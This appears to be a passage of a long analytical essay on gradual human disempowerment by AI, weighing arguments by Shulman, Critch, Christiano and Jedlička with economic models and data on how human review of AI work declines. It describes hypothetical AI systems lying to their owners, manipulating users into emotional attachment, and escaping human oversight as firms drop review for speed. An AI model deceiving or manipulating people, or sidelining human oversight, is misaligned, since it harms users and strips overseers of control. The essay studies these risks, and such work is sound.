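A company in the production web has too many competitors to slow down alone, but Shulman pointed out that only a few governments would have to agree. The United States then produced more than $20 trillion a year, the United States with its NATO allies and Japan more than $40 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. By these figures, the US-allied bloc and China together produced over 40 per cent of world output. Their share was probably higher, because the world total appears to adjust for local prices while the national figures do not. At market exchange rates the world produced about $85 trillion in 2020, which would give them nearly two-thirds. Shulman added that AI and computing were even more concentrated, with only a couple of leading chip firms.

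These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. They would still need a warning they believed, and Shulman thought one-to-one alignment would provide it if it worked well enough that a leader's own AI would not blatantly lie about a coming extermination. AI advisers far more capable than any human would then tell presidents and many company heads the likely results of a war or an unregulated haven for AI, including their own deaths.

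At home, the advisers would detect an AI company's attempt to overthrow the government and help suppress it. Abroad, the leading powers could force a slowdown on everyone else. They could also give up a good deal of speed for safety and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman expected their motive to resemble the fear of nuclear war more than concern about climate change. A government that cuts emissions pays now for benefits that go mostly to other people, many of them not yet born, whereas leaders who prevent extinction also save their own lives.

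This changes how version 1c of the production web should go, where strict countries give way to lax ones. On Shulman's view, great powers would not give way to small lax countries, because they could threaten them, cut off their chips or occupy them. The story is much more plausible if one of the lax countries is the United States or China.

Shulman said his argument would fail if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers in AI or weapons of mass destruction before the leading powers could block them, because a handful of governments could then no longer impose anything. He also granted that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably would not. He claimed that competition among corporate boards could hardly produce Critch's endings unless alignment failed extremely badly in both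 companies and governments. He thought systems that tried to help their owners, and did not lie to them or murder them, would remove most of the risk.

Another commenter supported the nuclear comparison by imagining a history in which the United States and the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons in every war where the weapons offered a passing advantage, and destroyed each other in the 1950s. Governments would have to be about that reckless to keep deploying dangerous AI after a series of worsening incidents. The commenter thought that all the slow stories depend on stupidity and poor coordination lasting for some time. This has no exact historical precedent, though the response to COVID-19 and the approach of the Second World War come close. The fast stories depend less on either, because the systems go wrong before anyone has much chance to react.

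### Critch: a shift too small to alarm anyone

Critch asked Shulman whether he meant that American and Chinese culture would not race to the bottom in displacing human control, and whether he could put a percentage on it. Critch himself gave at least a 10 per cent chance that such a race would happen and end in extinction this century, and at most about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single power. He said he would bet at those odds if a market could settle the bets.

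Critch added that both numbers had fallen a lot in about three years, because computer scientists had begun to discuss harms more openly and governments were pressing to regulate the industry. Both changes are forms of pushback, so he already accepted that pushback lowers the risk.

Critch's 10 per cent includes cases where nobody has solved alignment, so it doesn't measure his disagreement with Shulman. Shulman answered that he also considered the scenario a substantial possibility if it included a "robot rebellion" with software from more than one company or country. They differed over how much of the 10 per cent would remain if each system served its owner. Shulman thought most of it would disappear, and Critch gave no separate figure for that case.

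Critch explained how the process might escape government control. In his scenario, two cultures, A and B, have powerful AI and want to preserve human values. A subculture in A comes to care more about efficient business than about those values, but the change is subtle enough that the leaders of A and B never meet to discuss it. The subculture comes to dominate A's public discussion and makes A more productive, for instance by building fully automated companies. A then begins to threaten B, but A's leaders now have little power over the subculture, and B lets a similar one develop in order to keep up. Each subculture's machines are loyal to its members, who eventually lose control of their own existence too, perhaps willingly or through carelessness.

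Critch argued that small advantages add up without provoking a response. Suppose the subculture's methods add one percentage point a year to A's growth. That is too little in any one year to prompt a summit, but after 30 years A's economy would be about 35 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been. Critch added that the subculture would have a reason to persuade others that it was harmless, and that people in B who wanted more influence would often find it easiest to invest in the subculture or copy it.

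This would probably deceive an ordinary ministry. It is less convincing against Shulman's advisers, since a system that forecasts better than any human might notice a shift that a busy minister would miss. But an accurate forecast might not be enough. If the adviser reports that present policy will cost people control in 30 years, the minister's problem is much more like climate change than nuclear war. The catastrophe is distant, each year adds only a little to it, and someone else will be in office when it arrives. So the more gradual the process is, the less Shulman can rely on leaders' fear for their own lives.

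### Would leaders get good advice and follow it?

Shulman's argument also depends on leaders being able to tell good advisers from bad ones. The reader who had described a hypothetical war between two governments with loyal but strategically inept AI systems pressed him on this. Shulman could imagine bargaining problems that ended in mutual destruction, but thought this should not come as a surprise, because the systems should give calibrated forecasts of it. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten.

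The reader was less sure, and recalled that states have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. If leaders did judge their systems correctly, that might be only because a research programme had already given them the means, including simulations that test how a system behaves in a conflict, tools to inspect how it reasons about other AI systems, and enough time working with both. Shulman doubted that technical research on multi-agent learning would help much, since aligned systems could do that research once they were smart enough. If the reader is right, that may be too late, because leaders need the tests before they decide what to delegate. A right to take back control would not settle the matter either, because leaders in the middle of a fast war may think that using it would put them at a decisive disadvantage.

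In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman described how trustworthy superhuman advisers could change government, including how they could have helped people avoid the COVID-19 pandemic. He thought that once experience had clearly shown that following such advice was wise, ignoring it would look less like an understandable mistake and more like falsifying the accounts. That would put pressure on leaders who did not want to listen. But advisers earn this kind of trust on questions that events answer within a few years, such as those about epidemics and budgets. A forecast of a permanent loss of control can be confirmed only when it is too late to act on it.

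In an online discussion of Shulman's views, a commenter raised the separate worry that people are vulnerable to manipulation, and that AI may help those who exploit human weaknesses much more than those who try to protect people. The commenter argued that developers could easily train a system to make its users fall in love with it by rewarding it for success, but that nobody knows how to train one to defend users against this, and many users might not want the defence. The commenter expected Shulman to reply that honest advisers would warn lawmakers, but doubted that this would be enough. Lawmakers might not care, and a system that predicts such harms both honestly and persuasively is harder to build than one that manipulates. The advisers might also understand long chains of cause and effect too late to design good rules.

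### Jedlička: the missing resistance

Jedlička thinks the 2025 paper and another gradual scenario, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, both treat people as onlookers. His objection does not depend on AI systems being honest.

Kasirzadeh's scenario, as Jedlička summarises it, is one of accumulating risks, in contrast to "decisive" accounts in which one abrupt event causes the catastrophe. Many less severe harms from AI build up and weaken political and economic systems until these can no longer absorb shocks. Kasirzadeh calls the combination the Perfect Storm MISTER, after manipulation by AI assistants, insecurity (of computers, biology and knowledge), surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and infringement of rights. The harms slowly converge, then set off a sequence of events that ends in society's irreversible collapse. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, by contrast, institutions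 may go on working very well but no longer serve people.

Jedlička says that both accounts include only positive feedback, which makes matters worse, and leave out negative feedback, which would slow the process down. Critch's control loop does correct disturbances, but it restores the trend towards automation, while Jedlička is looking for loops that pull society back towards human control.

He traces the omission to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. He prefers a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. His paper describes several ways in which people might hesitate to adopt a technology, abandon it or fight over it.

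The earliest is interpretation. People respond to what they believe is happening, and their response can change the facts. If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Similarly, whether the public blames AI for a round of redundancies may matter more than whether AI caused it.

Beliefs of this kind can lead to organised action. Marx's analysis of industrial society helped to shape real class conflicts by giving workers' movements a programme, and their conservative and fascist opponents drew on ideas of their own. Jedlička imagines something similar with AI. "AI-loyalists", whose wages or profits depend on the industry, would defend its expansion, and "anti-AI radicals", who had lost work or autonomy to AI, would define themselves against the loyalists. He thinks workers displaced by AI may organise better than those displaced by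 earlier waves of automation, because many of them are highly skilled.

Countries would also react differently. The European Union has strong traditions of labour protection and market regulation, the Communist Party tightly controls China's economy, and the United States has relied largely on voluntary measures. Early choices can become hard to reverse, which economists call *path dependence*. Jedlička therefore doubts that all these societies would end up with the same "global and permanent" disempowerment.

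The last mechanism is psychological and could weaken or strengthen pushback. In a study by Nozawa and colleagues (2026) that Jedlička cites, children became attached within days to robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. Talking machines might inspire stronger attachments, and adults who had grown up with them might defend them politically. But a machine that behaves like a strict nanny could provoke *reactance*, the urge to restore a freedom that someone feels they are losing.

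### A revolt against a forecast

These mechanisms lead to the idea in Jedlička's title, the *social singularity*. This is a sudden break in how society behaves, caused by people expecting a technological singularity, the supposed point at which AI development takes off beyond human control or prediction. The response has to be powerful enough to redirect how companies and governments develop, deploy or govern AI, so ordinary protest or slow regulation would not qualify.

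In most scenarios, the technology arrives and then society reacts, but people could react earlier, to the forecast itself, as depositors do in a bank run. A widely believed forecast of disempowerment might then prevent it by frightening people into action. It could also fail to do so if governments ignored the warnings. The same expectation can also drive people to build AI faster, since a state that expects superhuman AI to decide the next century may conclude that it must have it first.

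Jedlička does not say when such a break might come. Revolutions often surprise even the people who take part in them, and he allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, seemingly from nowhere. This makes his view hard to refute, since decades of calm would be compatible with it.

### What happened after earlier resistance

Jedlička uses history to illustrate patterns and does not claim that AI will repeat any of them. His cases show convincingly that new technology often provokes organised conflict. Whether they support optimism depends on how those conflicts turned out.

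| Case | What people did | What became of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Printing, from the 15th century | Religious reformers and their opponents used it to fight over authority, and it may have fed the wars that followed. | Presses spread across Europe. |
| Textile machinery in England, 1811–12 | The Luddites broke machines. | Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime, and the mills continued to mechanise. |
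| Threshing machines in England, 1830–34 | Farm labourers broke them in the Swing Riots. | The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged that the machines did not return on the old scale. |
| British railways, 1846 | Parliament intervened in a commercial "war" over the width of the track. | Railways went on expanding, and one width became the standard. |
| American film and television writing, 2023 | Writers went on strike, partly over AI. | Studios accepted limits on how they could use AI in scripts. |

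Resistance changed the terms on which people used a technology more often than it stopped them from using it. The farm labourers came closest to stopping one, but labour in their country was plentiful and cheap, so a farmer without a machine lost little. Nuclear power in Germany is a stronger precedent, which Jedlička does not use. The last reactors there closed in 2023 after decades of protest. But other countries kept their reactors, and Germany could get its electricity in other ways. A country that gave up AI might find it harder to replace.

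Societies could still avoid disempowerment by changing the terms on which they use AI, without abolishing it. Rules that kept people in the important decisions would be enough if they lasted.

### Does the 2025 paper already have an answer?

Kulveit and colleagues could reply that they considered resistance. Votes and protests are part of explicit alignment, which they expect to weaken as problems in the economy, the state and culture make each other worse. Jedlička reports that they only briefly discuss a violent future, in which they expect AI-equipped security forces to keep any revolution in check. So it is a little unfair to call the people in their scenario passive, since they try to resist and gradually lose the means to do so.

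This mutual reinforcement explains why resistance would become harder, but it does not show that resistance would come too late. People could stop a great deal early on, when they would see little reason to, but would have lost that power by the time the need was obvious. Whether they succeed depends on how angry they become while employers and governments still need them. The 2023 writers' strike was well timed because studios could not yet do without writers.

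Jedlička's social singularity is therefore a better reply to the 2025 paper than the example of the Luddites, because people who act on a forecast can act while a strike still hurts. But anticipatory disinvestment could also leave a profession with no recruits, and so with no one to strike, and the same headline could produce both reactions.

In the interview, Shulman argued that a pause in AI development would achieve much more late than early, and that an early pause, especially a voluntary one, might use up the willingness to pause later, when it would matter more. Waiting makes sense for a government that still commands an army and gets better advice every year, but it is bad for clerks or drivers, whose bargaining power is greatest before machines can do their jobs. If citizens wait until the time that suits governments, they will depend on governments to act for them.

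### Less risk, or a different one?

The government intervention Shulman describes would lower the chance of Critch's endings. Leaders who learned that the water and oxygen would run out would have a very strong reason to stop the companies, and could do so while the factories were still within their reach. Intervention would do much less to prevent comfortable powerlessness, which doesn't threaten leaders' lives. A state strong enough to shut down an AI haven, with automated soldiers and tax revenue from automated firms, no longer needs its citizens and could ignore them after rescuing them from the production web.

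The conflicts that Jedlička expects could prevent disempowerment or hasten it. He acknowledges that a failed uprising may strengthen the existing order for decades. A government that has just faced a general strike also has a new reason to automate its police and power stations. The civil war that stops governments from closing the production web in Critch's version 1c would be fought partly against people who depend on the companies to survive, and who closely resemble Jedlička's AI-loyalists. If the two camps controlled different states, those AI-equipped powers might go to war.

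Differences between countries also make a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely, and a country that kept people in charge would give the others a point of comparison. But the same differences provide the lax jurisdictions that wear down strict ones in version 1c. Jedlička does not say which effect would be stronger. He describes his mechanisms as a way to widen the range of scenarios, and leaves later research to specify when each becomes decisive.

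Some of that evidence could come fairly soon. We can check whether limits on AI that workers win survive the next contract, when the employer has better alternatives, and whether a region that adopts strict rules keeps them once its neighbours grow faster.

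## How much is gained by dropping human control

Critch's argument and that of Kulveit and colleagues both work only if companies and states that drop human control outgrow those that keep it, by enough and for long enough that the holdouts lose their markets or their independence. A region that keeps people in charge has little to fear from neighbours that grow only slightly faster. Christiano thought the difference in growth would be tiny, and gave a short calculation to support this.

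### What it costs to care about people

Christiano imagined an economy in which the average owner saves and reinvests 99 per cent of income, while he himself saves 95 per cent and spends the rest on things he values. He estimated that his share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. He didn't show his calculation, but a formula for the share is easy to derive.

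Suppose that all income comes from wealth, as it might once machines do the work, and that every owner earns the same return *r*. If an owner saves a fraction *s* of income, their wealth grows at the rate *rs*. The whole economy, with an average savings rate *S*, grows at the rate *rS*. After a time *t*, the economy has grown by a factor

G = e^(rSt)

and the owner's wealth has grown by e^(rst), which equals G^(s/S). Dividing the owner's growth by the economy's gives the change in the owner's share:

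new share = old share × G^(s/S − 1)

For Christiano's numbers the exponent is about −0.04, and his share shrinks to about 0.69 of its original size. He therefore slightly overestimated the loss, which is about a third. A rougher method comes closer to his answer. The economy doubles about 13.3 times as it grows 10,000-fold, and losing 4 per cent of one's share at each doubling leaves about 0.58.

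The return and the time drop out of the formula, so the loss depends only on how much the economy grows. At 3 per cent a year, 10,000-fold growth would take about 310 years. If output doubled every four years, it would take 53 years.

Assuming a constant savings gap may even overstate how far a bloc falls behind by supporting its people, because the expense of keeping them at a given standard of living stays the same while the economy grows. Suppose a bloc spends a fixed amount on its people, equal to a fraction *c* of its initial output, while an equally large rival spends nothing on people and reinvests everything. When the rival has grown by a factor G, the bloc's size relative to the rival is 1 − c + c/G. If *c* is three quarters, roughly the proportion of world output that households and governments consume now, the bloc falls towards a quarter of its rival's size. If *c* is a tenth,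 it falls only towards nine tenths.

This fits both Critch's view that ignoring people brings an advantage early on and Christiano's view that the disadvantage of providing for them doesn't keep growing. But the example gives the rival an extreme head start by assuming it has no people to feed from the first day, even though real blocs would begin with citizens to support.

### What it costs to be slow

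Everything so far assumes that people cost money but don't lower the return on what their company or country invests. Critch worried mainly about speed. In his account, boards give up their alignment check-ins because the meetings slow the company down. If human control slows growth, we can replace s/S in the formula with *k*, the owner's growth rate as a fraction of the rivals' rate. The owner's share is then multiplied by G^(k − 1), so small changes in *k* have a large effect on it.

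| Growth rate compared with rivals | Share left when rivals have grown 10-fold | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 per cent (Christiano's savings gap) | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 90 per cent | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 50 per cent | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The table treats the owner as small. If two blocs instead start out equal and one grows at 90 per cent of the other's rate, the slower bloc ends with about 28 per cent of their combined output. If it grows at half the other's rate, it ends with about 1 per cent.

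The slowest owner still becomes 100 times richer and could buy many more manufactured goods, whose prices should fall as factories improve. But if land prices rise in line with the whole economy, the owner can afford only a hundredth as much land as before. This is the problem of the monkeys with index funds, and the formula shows when it would arise. Falling behind by a third is unpleasant, but falling behind by 99 per cent could leave people unable to pay for space, water and energy.

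The formula leaves out taxes, war and theft. Christiano thought that taxes typically move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than his savings gap would cost. He guessed that Critch expected low-tax countries to win out, but thought this would happen even more slowly and matter much less than what countries seize from each other in wars. He also thought that competition would most obviously do harm through insecure property or war between blocs that save at different rates. A bloc with 28 per cent of output may be rich but unable to defend itself, so a moderate loss under peaceful competition could become total if the stronger side used its advantage.

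### Why would human control keep a company slow?

Christiano asked Critch why people who care only about power would gain a lasting advantage over people who care about human flourishing, who can also invest their money to gain influence.

Critch's answer drew on Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with unified values might outcompete groups whose members want different things, because they coordinate more easily. Critch thought the production-maximising parts of two rival cultures could end up cooperating better than the cultures themselves do. Christiano asked for a concrete case, arguing that an American manufacturer that gave its know-how to Chinese manufacturers would do worse than one that sold it, so competition should eliminate firms that gave it away. Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. But Christiano had already pointed out that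 such firms would face the same bargaining problem as anyone else, and Critch did not explain why they would be better at solving it.

Speed is a more convincing source of advantage. Suppose a company takes nine days to design a product and one day to have a manager check it. Skipping the check makes the company about 11 per cent faster. Now suppose software does the design work 100 times faster, in about two hours. The cycle then takes 1.09 days with the check and 0.09 days without it, so skipping the check makes the company about 12 times as fast. The advantage of skipping the check grows because the rest of the work takes less time.

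Companies can soften this by working on other products while the manager reads, hiring more managers, or checking only the decisions that matter most. Whether that is enough depends on how much output one person can supervise, and software companies have begun to produce data on this.

### Review at one software company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within twelve months. The measure of output was *pull requests*, proposed changes to a program that colleagues can inspect before they are added. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The paper compares each developer's output before and after they took up AI tools, and removes company-wide trends by using colleagues whose AI use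 did not change in the same months as a comparison group.

Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The researchers' preferred estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by about 46 per cent, and that the rest of the rise reflects trends across the company. Two other statistical methods gave gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, the latter not statistically significant. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The number of reviewers did not grow as fast as the number of pull requests.

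| | Before the order | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, whole company | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers who review | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests that received a real comment from a reviewer rose by about two thirds. Their share fell from 39 to 21 per cent, but the total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its original level. If the company had required real comments on 39 per cent of pull requests and its reviewers had found no extra time, it could have handled only about 1.7 times its original volume. By this crude measure, keeping the old level of scrutiny would have reduced the company's output by almost half.

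This is the production web's mechanism on a small scale. The officer asked for more output, and human review declined because it had become the slowest step. Late in the study the company also began to approve some changes automatically. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer than others to go from first human review to acceptance, after adjusting for size, author and month.

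It is unclear whether the company lost anything. Engineers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss failures in use and code that becomes hard to maintain, problems that may take years to appear. He and colleagues regard the case as an upper bound for the industry, since the company put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects. In code projects created before 2022, AI use raised output by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent, compared with 44 per cent in newer ones.

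### More code, few more products

A rise in pull requests does not necessarily bring a similar rise in revenue. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. With all the tools combined, *commits* (saved bundles of changes) rose by 180 per cent, the number of projects that developers worked on by 50 per cent, and releases of finished software by only 30 per cent. New apps also became more common in app marketplaces, but total use of new apps did not increase in any of the four marketplaces the economists examined.

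Their explanation is that each stage of production needs human effort as well as material from the stage before. In their model, the parameter φ (phi) is how much AI output a given amount of human review can cover. If φ is low, extra AI output piles up waiting for review. If φ is infinite, the output needs no human review at that stage.

The model also limits what faster machines can achieve while people remain in the process. Demirer and colleagues estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between incoming material and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. With this value, even an infinite supply of incoming material multiplies a stage's output by at most

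(1 − θ)^(−1/3)

where θ (theta) is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when incoming material rises by 1 per cent. If θ is 0.5, the limit is about 1.26, and if θ is 0.9, it is about 2.15. The economists hold human effort fixed when they derive this limit, although in practice developers would spend less time writing and more time reviewing.

The limit supports both sides of the argument. A company can automate most of its work and gain little as long as some later step still waits for a person, so holdouts may not fall far behind for years. But the slowest human step also holds back the gains from all the others, so a company gains more by removing it as the machines around it improve. The estimates cover firms that sped up the early stages. No firm in the data had removed people from every stage, so the estimates cannot show how much a firm would gain by doing so.

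Customers are another human bottleneck, because people have only so many hours to use apps. In Critch's production web, the companies sell mostly to each other, so this limit would no longer apply.

### What firms report

If removing people already gave companies a decisive advantage, that advantage should show up in profits. *The state of AI in 2026*, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) for the consultancy McKinsey, reports a survey of 1,719 people at all levels of organisations, conducted in May and June. Among companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 per cent said they were using AI agents at scale, up from 27 per cent a year before. Among smaller companies, the share stayed at 22 per cent. Yet 37 per cent of all respondents reported any effect of AI on operating profit, about the same as the year before, and only about 6 per cent attributed at least 5 per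 cent of profit to AI and called its effect significant.

The respondents were reporting their own impressions, and McKinsey advises companies on AI. Flat profits are also compatible with Critch's story, in which competition makes companies pass the savings on to customers as low prices. A better test would compare how fast the companies grow.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that with a survey that asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about output. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. A firm that missed that gain every three years while its competitors made it would take about 260 years to shrink to half its original size relative to them. Executives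 may be poor forecasters of a technology that changes this fast, but a gap that small would give societies a long time to respond.

Official figures suggest that most American firms haven't adopted AI far enough to remove human control. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20 per cent of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and 37 per cent of those with at least 250 employees did. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the national figure rising from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent by early October 2026.

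Earlier figures are not comparable. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and it now asks whether they use it in any business function. The broader question raised the numbers even though firms had not changed what they did. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, therefore charts the old and new series separately, and shows use rising in firms of every size since the change.

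Most firms that use AI also use it in only part of their business. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which is based on a special supplement to the Census survey, 57 per cent of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions. A firm can use AI in marketing for decades while people still make all its important decisions.

### Do markets pick the fastest firm?

The formula also relies on companies acting efficiently, a premise that one reviewer doubted. It assumes that whoever earns more reinvests more and grows. Real companies may instead spend years hoarding cash, protecting a comfortable monopoly or keeping managers whom the owners like.

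The adoption figures support the reviewer on timing, since roughly three quarters of American businesses still did not report using AI in autumn 2026. But the reviewer thought large firms had the most freedom to lag behind, while the Census data show that they adopt AI more often than small firms. An inefficient market can also move too fast. He and colleagues mention that Shopify expected every employee to use AI effectively and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who would not adopt it. If many executives act like this while most survey respondents see no effect on profit, companies may cut human review because doing so is fashionable, even where the review is worth its cost.

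New firms could also do the work that old ones avoid. The weak gains in the software company's older code suggest that a business with 20 years of accumulated systems would benefit less from AI than one that started last year. Old firms might then never automate fully and might lose their customers to newcomers. The shift would be slower than in Critch's stories, because newcomers need time to build factories, win licences and earn trust. If the reviewer is right, people have more time, but the danger remains unless customers or regulators keep preferring firms that people run.

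### When trading became too fast for people

Speed is nearly the whole advantage in some industries, most clearly in share trading. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a September 2010 report by the staffs of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission, describes what this led to.

On the afternoon of 6 May, with prices already falling, a large trader started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and finished in about 20 minutes. The same trader had earlier sold a similar amount partly by hand, with programs that also took account of price and time, and that sale took more than five hours.

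High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the trading volume, which made the selling program sell faster. Share prices, already down by more than 4 per cent that day, fell another 5 or 6 per cent in minutes. In more than 300 shares and funds, trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their value moments earlier.

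Many trading firms had set their systems to stop in such conditions so that people could look at what was happening. Each firm acted sensibly, but their withdrawal left fewer buyers and made prices fall further. The exchange that handled the futures then halted trading in them for five seconds, after which the selling eased and prices began to recover.

Regulators added more halts soon afterwards. From June 2010 they stopped trading for five minutes in any of the largest companies' shares whose price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. They later replaced this rule with limits on how far a price can move in a short time. A halt doesn't reduce any trader's lead over the others, because it stops them all at once. In the formula's terms, it lowers everyone's growth rate equally and leaves *k* at 1. By contrast, a firm that checked every trade by hand would have lost its business to faster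 rivals.

The episode supports Critch's claim that speed can push people out of decisions even when firms would accept a pause. But exchanges had unusual advantages. They could stop all trading in a share at once, noticed the problem within seconds, and could cancel many of the worst trades afterwards. When a company buys up a valley's water over ten years, there is no similar record of obvious mistakes, and nobody can cancel the purchases.

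### What data would settle the question

The most useful step would be to measure *k* for companies that differ in how much authority they leave to people. Researchers could follow several hundred firms in one industry for ten years and record which decisions take effect without a person's approval, what each firm earns and reinvests, and which firms fail. They would have to measure value added rather than count pull requests, and check that the fast-growing firms were not just the ones that could afford to automate first. The Census Bureau could make this much easier by adding a question about human approval to its survey.

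Experiments could answer part of the question sooner. Developers at the company He and colleagues studied chose when and how much to use AI, and the company never assigned review at random. Another company could skip human review for a random half of its low-risk changes, then compare the two halves on failures, repair costs and speed over two years. If the unreviewed changes needed expensive repairs, firms would have a selfish reason to keep people involved.

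Economists could also re-estimate φ for each generation of AI tools. If an hour of human review covers ten times as much work whenever machines produce ten times as much, supervision costs a constant fraction of output, and Christiano's estimate is about right. If φ grows more slowly than machine output, human control becomes more expensive with every improvement. Firms that kept it might grow at 95 per cent of their rivals' rate in one decade and 50 per cent in the next. Critch's concern would then be justified even if every early study had found a small gap.

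## Do economies, states and cultures serve people only because they need them?

If a society that no longer needed its people kept serving them, falling behind faster rivals would matter much less. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would, arguing that societies treat people well mainly because they need human work and thought. No society has ever been without that need, so the evidence comes from partial cases: a rich country whose workers receive a shrinking share of its income, states that depend on oil revenue, voters who have stopped working, and beliefs that ruined the people who held them.

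### What workers earn and what consumers buy

According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP), and the labour share of income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. By these figures, people in the US economy mostly make things for other people.

The spending figure still holds, though the labour share has changed more. Consumers were spending at an annual rate of $22.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, about 68 per cent of an economy of roughly $33 trillion, according to *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026) in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database.

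| Measure of the labour share | What it covers | Latest value | Comparison with the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn World Table, which Kulveit and colleagues use | Whole economy, with an estimate for the self-employed | About 60% | Stable for over a century, in their description |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Businesses outside farming, about 76% of GDP | 53.0%, third quarter of 2026 | Lowest since the series began in 1947 |
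| Commerce Department | Employees' pay and benefits, whole economy | 49.6%, third quarter of 2026 | Peak of about 58% in 1970 |

The second row comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and the third from a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times, *Who Is—and Who Isn't—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. The levels are not comparable, because the Bureau leaves out government, where most of the recorded output is staff pay, and the Commerce Department's figure leaves out the self-employed. The gap between 60 and 53 therefore does not mean that workers have lost 7 per cent of national income. But both official series have fallen a long way from their past levels, and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half of the income the country generated.

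AI cannot be the main reason for the decline in workers' share of income, which began in the 1970s. Economists blame cheaper computing, imports, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the growth of very productive firms with few employees. Alphabet earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with fewer than a tenth as many employees. Part of the decline is a measurement artefact, because many partners in law firms and hedge funds now take their pay as business profit and the Commerce Department counts it that way. The economist Elise Gould, who raised this problem, still thinks the main cause is that workers lack the leverage to bid up their wages. Loukas Karabarbounis, an economist at the University of Minnesota, thinks AI could already be adding to the decline, because some of the tasks it can do used to belong to highly paid people.

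The labour share is at a record low, while consumer spending is above its long-term average, which YCharts' *US Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026) gives as 64.4 per cent of GDP. This divergence matters for the premise because households also live on dividends, interest, pensions and borrowing, so their spending need not fall with wages, at least over a few decades.

Consumer spending's 68 per cent share of GDP is less reassuring than it seems. It counts dollars, so a billionaire's yacht counts for as much as the groceries of several thousand families, and the share could stay the same while most people lost nearly all their influence over what the economy makes. The share can also fall quickly. FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025) shows it dropping from 81.8 per cent in 1932 to under 54 per cent in 1942, as the country recovered from the Depression and then went to war.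 American factories needed their workers more than ever in 1942, but the government decided what many of the factories made.

To detect the change they fear, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. Until statisticians collect this data, the official figures support only part of the economic premise. Most people's income does depend on somebody needing their work, but a moderate fall in that dependence has not yet reduced people's total consumption.

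### Why wages might rise before they collapse

The labour share could also give very little warning. Kulveit and colleagues base one of their diagrams on a simulation in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any cognitive task a person can. In the simulation, wages rise for a while as machines take over people's tasks, then collapse before the machines can do all of them.

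Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity and suppose that machines can do steadily more complex tasks over time. Automation pushes wages up by making the remaining human tasks scarce and valuable, because production still needs them. But it also pushes wages down by leaving more people competing for fewer tasks, and at some point there are more people than the remaining tasks can use.

A made-up example shows how the second force can suddenly outweigh the first. A workshop has 100 workers and 1,000 machines. Each product takes 20 steps, and each step takes an hour, whether done by a worker or by a machine that can do it.

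| Steps a machine can do | What holds production back | Products per hour | What one more worker would add per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Workers | 5 | 0.05 |
| 10 | Workers | 10 | 0.10 |
| 16 | Workers | 25 | 0.25 |
| 18 | Workers | 50 | 0.50 |
| 19 | Total hours of workers and machines | 55 | 0.05 |
| 20 | Total hours of workers and machines | 55 | 0.05 |

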